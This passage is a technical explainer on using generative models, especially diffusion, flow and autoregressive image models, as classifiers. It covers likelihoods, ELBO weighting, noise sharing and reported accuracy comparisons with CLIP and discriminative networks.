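# Generative models as classifiers, and what their likelihoods show about what they have learned

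## What does it mean to classify with a generative model?

A generative model is a statistical model, today usually a neural network, that learns how data is distributed, such as which images, sentences or measurements are common and which almost never occur. Such models are best known for producing new pictures and text, but many can also compute how probable an existing input is. Researchers can use this number, called a likelihood, to classify the input, test which of two inputs is more probable under the model, or flag an input that looks unlike the training data. Some also treat likelihoods as evidence of what a model has learned, and perhaps as better evidence than the answers of a network trained only to predict labels.

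### Two routes to a label

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for its label. A classifier needs the posterior $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A discriminative classifier learns the posterior directly and has no model of the input. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how inputs of each class look, together with the prior $p(y)$, how common each class is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

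$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')$$

The denominator $p(x)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the input regardless of label. It is the same for every label, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the label with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. If all classes are equally common, the classifier can also ignore the prior $p(y)$ and pick the label under which the input is most probable.

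The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) has a good analogy. Someone who only needs to tell German from Portuguese can listen for hard consonants and nasal sounds. Someone who learns to speak both languages has done far more work for the same task. The difference shows when a Finn walks in: the first listener may well label the Finnish as German with near certainty, while the second notices that it is improbable in both languages. (Neural networks trained as density models often fall short of the fluent speaker here.)

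The generative route is old. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace it back at least to the statistician Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. In its probabilistic form, linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. Put two such classes into Bayes' rule and the quadratic terms cancel, which leaves log-odds that are linear in the input:

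$$\log \frac{p(y{=}1 \mid x)}{p(y{=}0 \mid x)} = w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Logistic regression, the standard simple discriminative classifier, has exactly this form. So the two routes can arrive at the same posterior, and the Gaussian model still has something that logistic regression lacks, a density for $x$ itself. (Which route gets there with fewer training examples is a separate question, with its own theory.)

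Naive Bayes is the other classic example, and *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), which sorts text classifiers by the probability they model, counts it as generative. It assumes that the features of an input are independent once the class is known, so $p(x \mid y)$ is a product with one factor per feature. For a spam filter, the factors are word frequencies in spam and in ordinary mail. The assumption is false, since "San" makes "Francisco" much more likely, and a model that counts such words as separate pieces of evidence tends to be overconfident. Li and colleagues think that weak models of $p(x \mid y)$ held generative classifiers back, and that today's image and text generators have solved this problem.

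*On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (2026) uses "generative" for a model that writes out the label as a string of tokens. Such a model still outputs $p(y \mid x)$, so it is discriminative in the sense used here.

### Three uses of a likelihood

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and rearranging gives an identity that explains much of what follows:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

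The likelihood of an input under a label has one part that depends only on the input, one that depends on how well the input and label fit each other, and one that is constant for each class.

Classification compares labels for a fixed input $x$. The term $\log p(x)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels, no matter how large it is or how badly the model estimates it.

One can also compare two inputs, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Here $\log p(x)$ does not cancel, so every difference between the inputs affects the comparison, including differences irrelevant to the question. For example, a longer sentence usually has a lower probability than a shorter one because its probability is a product of more factors. This is why pairs that differ in only one respect are useful.

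The remaining use is to compare $p(x)$ for a single input with a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual method, which sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of the probability lies in the region where the density is above it, and classifies everything below it as an outlier. With no second input or label to compare against, no terms cancel, so the absolute value of the density has to be meaningful.

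A small example pulls these apart. Let inputs be single numbers from two equally common classes, one Gaussian with mean −1 and one with mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. The log-odds in favour of the +1 class are

$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2} = 2x$$

At $x = 10$ this is 20 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), or odds of about 485 million to one. But 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer mean. The density there is about $10^{-18}$ under the +1 class and $2 \times 10^{-27}$ under the −1 class. The chance that the +1 class produces a value of 10 or more is roughly one in $10^{19}$, so no realistic training set would contain such an input. At $x = 1$, the most typical member of its class, the posterior is only 88%. The posterior is therefore much closer to certainty for an input that is practically impossible under the model than for an ordinary one.

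Logistic regression with a weight of 2 and no bias would return the same log-odds of 20 nats, but no estimate of $p(x)$. The generative model also provides $p(x)$, though this doesn't help anyone who reads only the posterior, because computing the posterior divides $p(x)$ out.

### Why success at one use does not carry over

Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows how classification can still work when the other two uses fail. A density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. It rises where a change of coordinates squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. Suppose that, in the example of the two Gaussians, we replace each $x$ by the fraction of the whole population that lies below it. The change is reversible, so it loses no information. But the population is now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is exactly 1 everywhere, including at the points that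 used to be 10 and 1. No threshold can separate those points, and comparing the densities of any two inputs always gives a tie. The log-odds are still 20, because the rescaling multiplies both class densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh also construct changes of coordinates that reverse the ranking of inputs by density. In practice everybody agrees to use pixels, but not because density in pixel space tracks how strange an input is.

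It is easy to construct an example of the reverse failure. Suppose a model learns $p(x)$ perfectly but ignores the label, so that $p(x \mid y) = p(x)$ for every class. By the identity, its posterior equals the prior. The model can detect improbable inputs as well as any density can, but as a classifier it can only guess the most common class for every input.

Even the quality of a generative model's samples doesn't show how well it classifies. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) consider a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and from white noise otherwise. Nearly all its samples are noise, but its log-likelihood is at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats worse than the good model's, out of thousands for even a small image. For any real image, the good model's density is so much higher than the noise's that the good model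 almost entirely determines the mixture's posterior over labels. They advise testing a generative model directly on its intended task.

### Density and bits per dimension

A likelihood is an ordinary probability for text and a density, or probability per unit of volume, for continuous data. A density can exceed one at a single point, but it is never negative and must integrate to one over all possible inputs. This fixed total makes a density informative, because a model can only raise it in one region by lowering it elsewhere.

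Pixel values in digital images are integers from 0 to 255, but many models treat them as continuous. A continuous model could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes of density on the integers. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes the standard remedy, dequantization, which adds random noise, typically uniform between 0 and 1, to every value. Theis and colleagues show why this stops the spikes from raising the likelihood without limit. A continuous model defines a discrete one that gives each integer image all the probability in the unit cube above it, and the average log-density on the noisy data can never exceed the discrete model's average log-probability.

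Papers usually report the result in bits per dimension, where $D$ is the number of values in the input:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model assigns the image a higher probability. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $D = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ values, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 settings of each value scores 8. *Jet* (2024) interprets a score of 3.1 as an average uncertainty of 3.1 bits per value. An ideal compression scheme built on a model with that score would store the image in about 9,500 bits, compared with 24,576 uncompressed. The score also depends on the scale of the data, so dividing all pixel values by 256 lowers it by 8 bits per dimension without changing what the model has learned.

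Dividing by $D$ makes large effects look small. For this image, a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is a factor of nearly two billion in probability. The division also hides how little of a likelihood concerns the label. The identity implies that knowing the right label can raise $\log_2 p(x)$ by at most $-\log_2 p(y)$, which for ten equally common classes is 3.3 bits out of those 9,500. (A wrong label can lower it by any amount.) Training for likelihood therefore rewards a model almost entirely for things other than the class. Classification can still work because errors common to all labels cancel when the labels are compared.

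### How each kind of model computes a likelihood

A generative classifier needs $p(x \mid y)$, so the network in each of the following families takes the label $y$ as an extra input. We omit $y$ from the formulas where it makes no difference.

Autoregressive models, the family to which most language models belong, break the input into a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into an exact likelihood:

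$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) predicts an image one value at a time, row by row and pixel by pixel, with red before green and green before blue. Each prediction is a distribution over the 256 possible values, so the image's likelihood is a probability rather than a density. Generating an image this way is slow, because the network needs each value before it can predict the next. Scoring an existing image is much faster, because all the values are already known and the network can make its predictions in parallel. For text, Li, Kumar and Pathak put a token for the class at the start of the sequence and run the network once per class.

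Normalizing flows learn a reversible map from the data to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. If $z = g(x)$ is the point to which the map sends an input, then

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume around $x$. Le Lan and Dinh's argument relies on the same correction. The likelihood is exact, but the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this restricts the architecture, because every layer must be reversible and have a determinant that takes little compute to calculate.

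Variational autoencoders assume that a hidden variable $z$ produced each input. A decoder network gives $p(x \mid z)$, and the likelihood is an average over every value that $z$ could have taken, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. Nobody can compute that integral for a realistic network. An encoder network therefore proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the hidden values likely to have produced this input, and the model settles for the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

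$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), penalizes hidden values that stray from the prior. The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by exactly the divergence between the encoder's guess and the true distribution of $z$ given $x$. Comparing two labels by their ELBOs therefore assumes that the shortfalls are similar. If the encoder is much worse for one class, the wrong label can have the higher ELBO.

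Diffusion models, which produce most of today's generated images, also come with an ELBO. In place of a learned encoder they use a fixed procedure that adds Gaussian noise to the input, typically over 1,000 steps, until nothing else is left. The network learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ in the noisy input $x_t$ at step $t$. Up to a constant and a small term for the last step of denoising, the ELBO is

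$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{t} w_t \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) \right\|^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ a weight for each noise level. An input is probable, on this account, if the network is good at removing noise from it. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, drop the small term and set all the weights to one, as is common in training. The resulting denoising error is convenient, but its negative is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on anything. It is a stand-in for the log-likelihood.

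The likelihood can be computed more exactly with the probability-flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation), which defines a deterministic path from data to noise. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) derives this path, and one can track the density along it much as in a normalizing flow. But one accurate likelihood typically takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network, according to Ai, He and colleagues (2025) in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*. At that rate, choosing among a thousand labels would take between 100,000 and a million runs for a single image. They train a network to take long jumps along the path and predict the accumulated change in density, which cuts the number of runs by about two orders of magnitude. Diffusion classifiers use the denoising error instead, and pick the label for which it is lowest.

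## How is a diffusion model turned into a classifier?

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues built their diffusion classifier out of Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from captions, without training it any further. The user supplies an image $x$ and one caption per class, such as "a photo of a Samoyed, a type of pet". The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and a noise pattern $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian.
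2. Mix the noise into the image: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise.
3. Run the network on $x_t$ once with each caption, each time predicting $\epsilon$.
4. Record the squared error of each prediction.

After enough rounds the algorithm averages the errors for each caption and picks the caption with the lowest average.

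This works because a caption that fits the image makes the noise easier to predict. Under heavy noise, a white dog looks like a pale smudge, but the word "Samoyed" helps the network estimate the shape of its ears and muzzle. A better estimate of the dog's appearance helps the network separate the noise in $x_t$ from the image.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. A separate network first turns the 512 by 512 colour image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, which is 16,384 values instead of 786,432. Any likelihood the classifier estimates is therefore for the compressed image.

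### From the ELBO to an average error

At each noise level, the ELBO compares two Gaussian distributions over the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. One is the correct distribution given both $x$ and $x_t$. The other is the model's guess, which has only $x_t$ and the caption to go on. If both have variance $\sigma_t^2$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. That distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise, which is how the squared errors get into the bound. In full, it is

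$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)\right\|^2 - \log p_\theta(x \mid x_1, y)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to $t$.

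Li and colleagues drop $C$, which is the same for every caption, and the small term for the last denoising step, $\log p_\theta(x \mid x_1, y)$. They also set every weight $w_t$ to one. This leaves the average error from the algorithm. If all classes are equally common, exponentiating the negative errors and normalizing them gives a posterior over the captions.

### Why every class gets the same noise

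The error depends far more on the noise draw than on the caption. Here is an invented example, with four draws and two dog breeds:

| Draw | Error, first breed | Error, second breed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.409 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.377 | 0.375 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.447 | 0.003 |

Within each column, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than twenty times the average difference between the breeds. Yet the second breed has the lower error on every draw, and the differences between the two errors have a standard deviation of only 0.0008.

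Suppose each breed gets its own draws. If the first breed gets draw 3 and the second gets draw 2, the first breed wins by 0.149, which is about fifty times the real difference and in the wrong direction. Averaging would eventually fix this, but it would take about 4,000 draws per breed for the real difference to reach two standard errors. With shared draws, the difference reaches seven standard errors after only four draws.

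Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real errors, which they plotted for a photograph of a Great Pyrenees under the captions "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees". The errors varied widely from one noise pattern to the next, but the difference between the two captions' errors varied much less. The paper reports that even thousands of unpaired samples give estimates too imprecise to separate classes reliably. Comparing captions on the same noise is a paired statistical test, and it works here because classification needs only the differences between likelihoods.

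### Noise levels, elimination and cost

Some noise levels are more useful than others. When Li and colleagues used a single level per class on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, accuracy peaked at about $t = 500$. This makes sense because the caption adds almost no information when the image is still clear, and very heavy noise leaves hardly any image for the caption to fit.

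One might then expect the best strategy to be spending every draw near 500, but it isn't. With many draws, evenly spaced levels over the whole range gave the best accuracy, and repeating a few middle levels gained little. Li and colleagues suspect that sticking to a few levels biases the estimate of the ELBO. (It may also be that different levels reveal different features of the animal, so that repeating one level keeps asking the same question.)

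Classifying an image takes one run of the network for each combination of class and draw. To reduce the number of runs, Li and colleagues eliminate classes in stages. For Pets, every breed gets 25 draws, and the five with the lowest average error get another 225 each. This takes roughly 2,000 runs instead of 9,250, or 18 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, needs four stages and 100,000 runs per image. In 2023 that took about 1,000 seconds, so Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on only 2,000 ImageNet images.

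Using a fast discriminative model to pick 20 candidate classes beforehand cut the time to classify an ImageNet image to 150 seconds and raised accuracy from 61.4% to 62.6%, but accuracy on Pets fell by about a percentage point. The main results exclude this hybrid because it mixes the abilities of two models.

### How accurate was it?

The natural rival is CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Like the diffusion classifier, it works zero-shot, meaning that it needs the class names but no labelled examples of the classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, that Li and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 2.0, for an early CLIP built on a ResNet-50 network, and for the much stronger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14:

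| Test set | Diffusion classifier | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet (household objects, odd angles) | 43.4 | 40.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images, 10 classes) | 88.5 | 75.6 | 97.3 |
| STL-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 95.4 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Pets | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 65.9 | 79.9 |
| Food | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 |
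| Aircraft | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 |

These figures are now dated, but they were surprising for a model that nobody had trained to classify. The three models learned from different data, so the table doesn't show which kind of training is better. Stable Diffusion was also at a disadvantage because its makers filtered small and unattractive pictures out of its training data, and only 3.4% of the ImageNet test images would have passed their filters.

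The comparison also slightly favors the diffusion classifier, because Li and colleagues chose between the squared error and the absolute error for each test set. The absolute error has no justification in the ELBO, and they call it puzzling. With the squared error on every test set, accuracy on Flowers drops to 62.2%, below that of the early CLIP.

A comparison with other ways of getting labels out of Stable Diffusion reveals more about what the model has learned. A ResNet-50 trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion reached only 18.9% accuracy on ImageNet. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using the whole labelled training set, reached 56.6%. Classifying by denoising error beat both without using any labels, although the classifier trained on activations did better on Flowers and Aircraft.

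A second test used the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), which takes a class number instead of a caption and was trained only on ImageNet. As a classifier, it reached 79.1% accuracy at a resolution of 512 pixels and 77.5% at 256. Seven discriminative networks, which are trained to classify, were tested for comparison after training on the same images. ResNet-101 reached 77.7%, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the best of the seven, reached 81.2%. DiT's accuracy was in the same range even though it was trained only to generate images, and it beat all seven on ImageNet-A, a collection of especially hard photographs.

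### The same idea with Imagen

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, developed nearly the same method in parallel and could also test Imagen, a closed Google model. Imagen first generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels, working on the pixels directly, and two further diffusion models then enlarge it. Their score is the squared error in predicting the clean image instead of the noise. The two errors differ only by a factor that depends on the noise level:

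$$\left\|x - \hat{x}\right\|^2 = \frac{\left\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\right\|^2}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. Switching from one error to the other therefore amounts to changing the weights.

They also shared noise between classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, this cut the number of draws Imagen needed by a factor of about 100. They replaced the fixed elimination stages with a statistical test. After at least 20 draws, the algorithm compares each class with the current leader in a paired t-test and discards it if the leader is better at a significance level of 0.002. This gave a further eight- to tenfold saving. Easy images finish quickly, and hard ones can use up to 2,000 draws per class.

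Imagen reached 62.7% on ImageNet and Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached 61.9%. A large CLIP model scored 75.1% at its normal resolution but only 63.4% on the same shrunken images that Imagen was given. Clark and Jaini attribute their slight lead over Li and colleagues to better elimination and better weights. But Li and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Clark and Jaini scored higher on only one of the five shared test sets, ImageNet. On Pets, Clark and Jaini report 72.5%, while Li and colleagues report 87.4%. Details such as caption wording could matter as much as the refinements to elimination and weighting.

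Two of their findings bear on what the score measures. Imagen is good at drawing legible text and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is bad at it, and the gap reappears in classification: on photographs of house numbers, Imagen recognizes 62.7% of the digits and Stable Diffusion 13.4%. (Stable Diffusion also does badly on small images in general, so some of that gap has nothing to do with text.)

Imagen's enlarging models, which produce fine detail, are nearly useless as classifiers. The first got 16.1% on ImageNet. It receives the small image as input, so it can denoise well under any caption. A diffusion model can evidently denoise very well while its errors contain almost no information about the class.

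### Why does the proper bound classify worse?

Setting all the weights to one looks like a shortcut that should cost accuracy. Li and colleagues checked this with DiT by putting the weights of the variational bound (another name for the ELBO) back in, and accuracy at 256 pixels fell from 77.5% to 71.6%. Clark and Jaini made a similar comparison on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about 100 classes. They also tried a hand-made weight, which they give as $e^{-7t}$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, on the error in the clean image. In percent:

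| Model and test set | Equal weights on the noise error | Variational bound | Hand-made weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT at 256 pixels, ImageNet | 77.5 | 71.6 | – |
| DiT at 512 pixels, ImageNet | 79.1 | 74.0 | – |
| Imagen, Caltech-101 | 56.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Caltech-101 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.0 |

The formula for $w_t$ suggests what goes wrong for DiT. On a common noise schedule, where $\beta_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 and $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the bound weights an error at step 2 about fifty times as heavily as one at step 500. At step 2 the image is almost clean, so the model has only grain and fine texture left to predict. These account for much of an image's likelihood but are little help in telling whether it shows a Samoyed.

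This weighting would do no harm in a perfect model, where errors unrelated to the class would be equal under every label and cancel. A real network's errors don't cancel exactly, and the bound gives the remaining errors its largest weights. Clark and Jaini similarly report that Imagen classifies poorly at very low noise levels, and their hand-made weights give those levels less influence.

Li and colleagues have a different explanation, that accuracy suffers when the weights depart from those used in training. The Imagen results count against this as a general rule, because Imagen was trained with equal weights on the noise error, and those gave it the lowest accuracy of the three weightings. In the table, the bound also beat equal weights on Caltech-101 for both models, though only barely for Stable Diffusion, so it is not always worse. The best weights seem to depend on the noise levels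 at which a particular model can tell classes apart.

Clark and Jaini point out that their weights still have a likelihood interpretation, as a bound for a model of slightly altered images. But they arrived at them by imitating weights fitted to labelled images from CIFAR-100, so it was accuracy that guided the choice. A high score from a diffusion classifier is therefore good evidence that the model's denoising depends on the class. It is weaker evidence about the model's likelihood as such, because the version closest to the likelihood is sometimes a clearly worse classifier. (The weights also set the scale of the scores, and with it how confident the classifier appears.)

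### Cheaper ways to compute the same score

Several later methods still use the denoising error but try to reduce the computation it takes. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the labels in a tree and discards whole branches, so it doesn't have to score a picture of a lorry against every breed of dog. It needs no training and keeps accuracy about the same.

*BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the computation in each run of the network. A diffusion network processes an image as a grid of tokens, one for each small patch, and merging similar tokens saves computation. On Pets, a standard merging method designed for image generation saved about 10% of the arithmetic and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, from 81.0%. *BiGain* merges tokens mainly in smooth regions and leaves edges alone, which limited the loss to 2.7 points for the same saving. As compression increased, classification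 generally suffered earlier and more sharply than image quality, another sign that generating realistic images and separating classes place different demands on a network.

Both methods still estimate the ELBO as a stand-in for the log-likelihood, though *BiGain* does so for a slightly altered network. Because the predicted class can change with the noise drawn, *Noise Matters* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to learn a noise pattern that gives the right answers. The error under this learned noise is still a useful score, but it no longer estimates the ELBO, which is an average over random Gaussian noise.

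### Training the gap between captions

Ordinary diffusion training lowers the error under the correct caption and doesn't use wrong captions. Li and colleagues found that, as a result, Stable Diffusion could barely distinguish two similar cat breeds, the Birman and the Ragdoll. They fine-tuned it on 175 pictures of the two breeds, with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded a higher error under the wrong breed. Accuracy on the pair rose from 45% to 85%.

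Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, turned this into a full training method. Let $d_p$ be the error under the correct caption and $d_n$ the error under a randomly chosen wrong one. In its most accurate version on their main test set, the loss is

$$\max\left\{d_p - d_n + \alpha\, d_p,\; 0\right\}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

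The loss reaches zero as soon as the wrong caption's error is 1% larger than the correct one's. The margin is proportional to the error because some faces are much harder to denoise than others. Simply maximizing the difference between the wrong and correct captions' errors, $d_n - d_p$, can make training unstable, with both errors growing.

Their main test set has seven facial expressions. Stable Diffusion scored 26.3% on it zero-shot, 83.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 87.2% with a fixed margin, and 90.1% with the proportional margin. The best discriminative model they list, which had already been trained on other face images, scored 92.2%. The larger gain is in speed, since the margin-trained model still scored 89.2% with a single draw per class, while the ordinary fine-tuned model scored 55.7%. The most useful noise level also moved from about $t = 400$ to about $t = 100$.

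The formula at test time is the same as before, but this loss does not reward a good model of faces once the 1% gap exists. High accuracy then shows that the network can learn to separate the classes, but it is much weaker evidence of what the network had already learned from generative training.

### Newer image models

Many recent image generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network learns the velocity that carries an image to noise along a straight line. With $x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$, that velocity is $v = \epsilon - x$. A predicted velocity $\hat v$ gives a prediction of the noise, $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,\hat v$, whose squared error is $(1-t)^2$ times that of $\hat v$. The same classification algorithm therefore works, again with different weights on the timesteps.

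*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3 as a classifier. Weighting the noise error equally across noise levels worked better than using the weights from the model's training. Stable Diffusion 3 is better than its predecessors at generating complex scenes, but it did worse on the paper's tests of matching captions to images, scoring 39% against 43%. It was also unusually sensitive to the choice of noise levels. Tuning the weights on 5% of the test data recovered much of the lost performance on real photographs.

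Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, tested two models on 100 of the ImageNet classes with 25 draws per class. DiT reached 86.3% accuracy, while MeanFlow, a flow-matching model built to generate images in very few steps, reached 50.3%. They suggest that MeanFlow does worse because its training target is noisy, since the network learns average velocities from individual examples. Noisy targets can't fully explain the gap, because ordinary diffusion models also learn from them.

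Their own classifier uses a visual autoregressive model, or VAR. It turns an image into 680 tokens, ordered by scale from coarse to fine, and predicts the tokens at each scale from those at coarser scales. The product of the predicted probabilities is the exact likelihood of the tokens, and computing it takes one run of the network per class. Unlike a diffusion classifier, it doesn't need to weight noise levels or rely on a bound.

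Even so, the plain VAR classifier scored only 83.3%, below DiT with 25 draws. Part of the problem is that a change to the image too small to see altered 69% of the tokens, and the likelihood changed with them. Chen and colleagues therefore sum the likelihood over several slightly disturbed copies of the image. They also fine-tune the model to raise an image's likelihood under the right label and lower it under a wrong one. To save computation, they shortlist classes using only the coarse scales; the first five scales hold only 55 of the 680 tokens. With these changes, VAR scored 89.3%, less than a point below the full two-stage DiT classifier, while using 89 times less computation. A ResNet-50 reached 91.9% with about a thousandth of the computation VAR still needs.

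An exact likelihood also has the advantage of splitting into one term per token. By comparing each token's probability with and without the label, Chen and colleagues can map which parts of the picture support "little blue heron" over "goose". Like margin training, the fine-tuning teaches the model about wrong labels directly, which makes it harder to tell how much of the final accuracy comes from generative training. The 83.3% is a better measure of what generative training alone had achieved.

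### Classifiers that no longer score the image

Some recent work with similar names does not compare image likelihoods. *Discriminative Flow Matching Via Local Generative Predictors* (2026) learns a flow from noise to a vector that represents the label. It generates a label for a given image and has no model of images, so it is discriminative. *Joint Flow Matching* (McAlister and Szymanski, 2026) models the joint distribution of images and labels. Its flow takes the image from noise to data while taking the label from data to noise, and running the flow in reverse classifies an image. This infers the label from the image instead of scoring the image under every class. McAlister and Szymanski report competitive accuracy and well-calibrated confidence.

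Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce the Gaussian Diffusion Classifier in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*. It is a generative classifier in the oldest sense, close to Fisher's. They generate 240 images per class with a fast version of Stable Diffusion and use DINOv2, a neural network, to summarize each image as 1,536 numbers. Then they fit one Gaussian to each class and classify new images by Bayes' rule. After about 28 hours of preparation, classifying an ImageNet image takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 1,133 seconds for the original diffusion classifier on the same hardware. Accuracy is 71.4%, ten percentage points higher than the original's.

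This is a likelihood of DINOv2's features, and it doesn't use the diffusion model's own density. It is also rough, because 240 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix over 1,536 features. Qi and colleagues add a tiny constant to the matrix's diagonal to make it invertible. It is hard to say how much of the 71.4% accuracy comes from the diffusion model. Better image generators gave better accuracy, so the samples matter. But the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues trained on generated images reached only 18.9%, which suggests that DINOv2, trained on real photographs, supplies much of the knowledge.

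## When does a generative classifier beat a discriminative one trained on the same data?

A fair test of generative and discriminative training gives both classifiers the same labelled examples, unlike the comparison of Stable Diffusion with CLIP. Researchers have mostly looked for a generative advantage when labelled examples are scarce or when the training data contains a shortcut.

### When examples are scarce

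The classic result comes from *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers: A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Naive Bayes* (Ng and Jordan, 2001). Naive Bayes and logistic regression both compute a weighted sum of $n$ features and choose between two classes by its sign, so both have a linear decision boundary. Naive Bayes computes the weights from how often each feature occurs in each class, while logistic regression searches directly for the weights that best fit the labels.

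With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. It converges to the best linear boundary there is, and the naive Bayes boundary is only one of the candidates. (Strictly, the proof is for a version that minimizes the number of training errors.) With $m$ examples, its error is, with high probability, at most

$$\text{error with unlimited data} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}\log\frac{m}{n}}\right)$$

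so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

Naive Bayes can get close to its limiting accuracy with a number of examples that grows only as $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of features. Each of its parameters is a simple frequency, and the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of examples, so guarding against a bad estimate among all $2n$ frequencies takes few extra examples as $n$ grows. For every frequency to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires about 450 examples per class with 100 features and about 680 with 10,000.

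Accurate frequency estimates don't guarantee accurate labels, because naive Bayes adds up $n$ votes, and small errors in each could add up to a large error in the total. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that the total is rarely close to a tie. This holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features aren't too strongly correlated within a class. They also assume that neither class is extremely rare and that no feature is almost constant.

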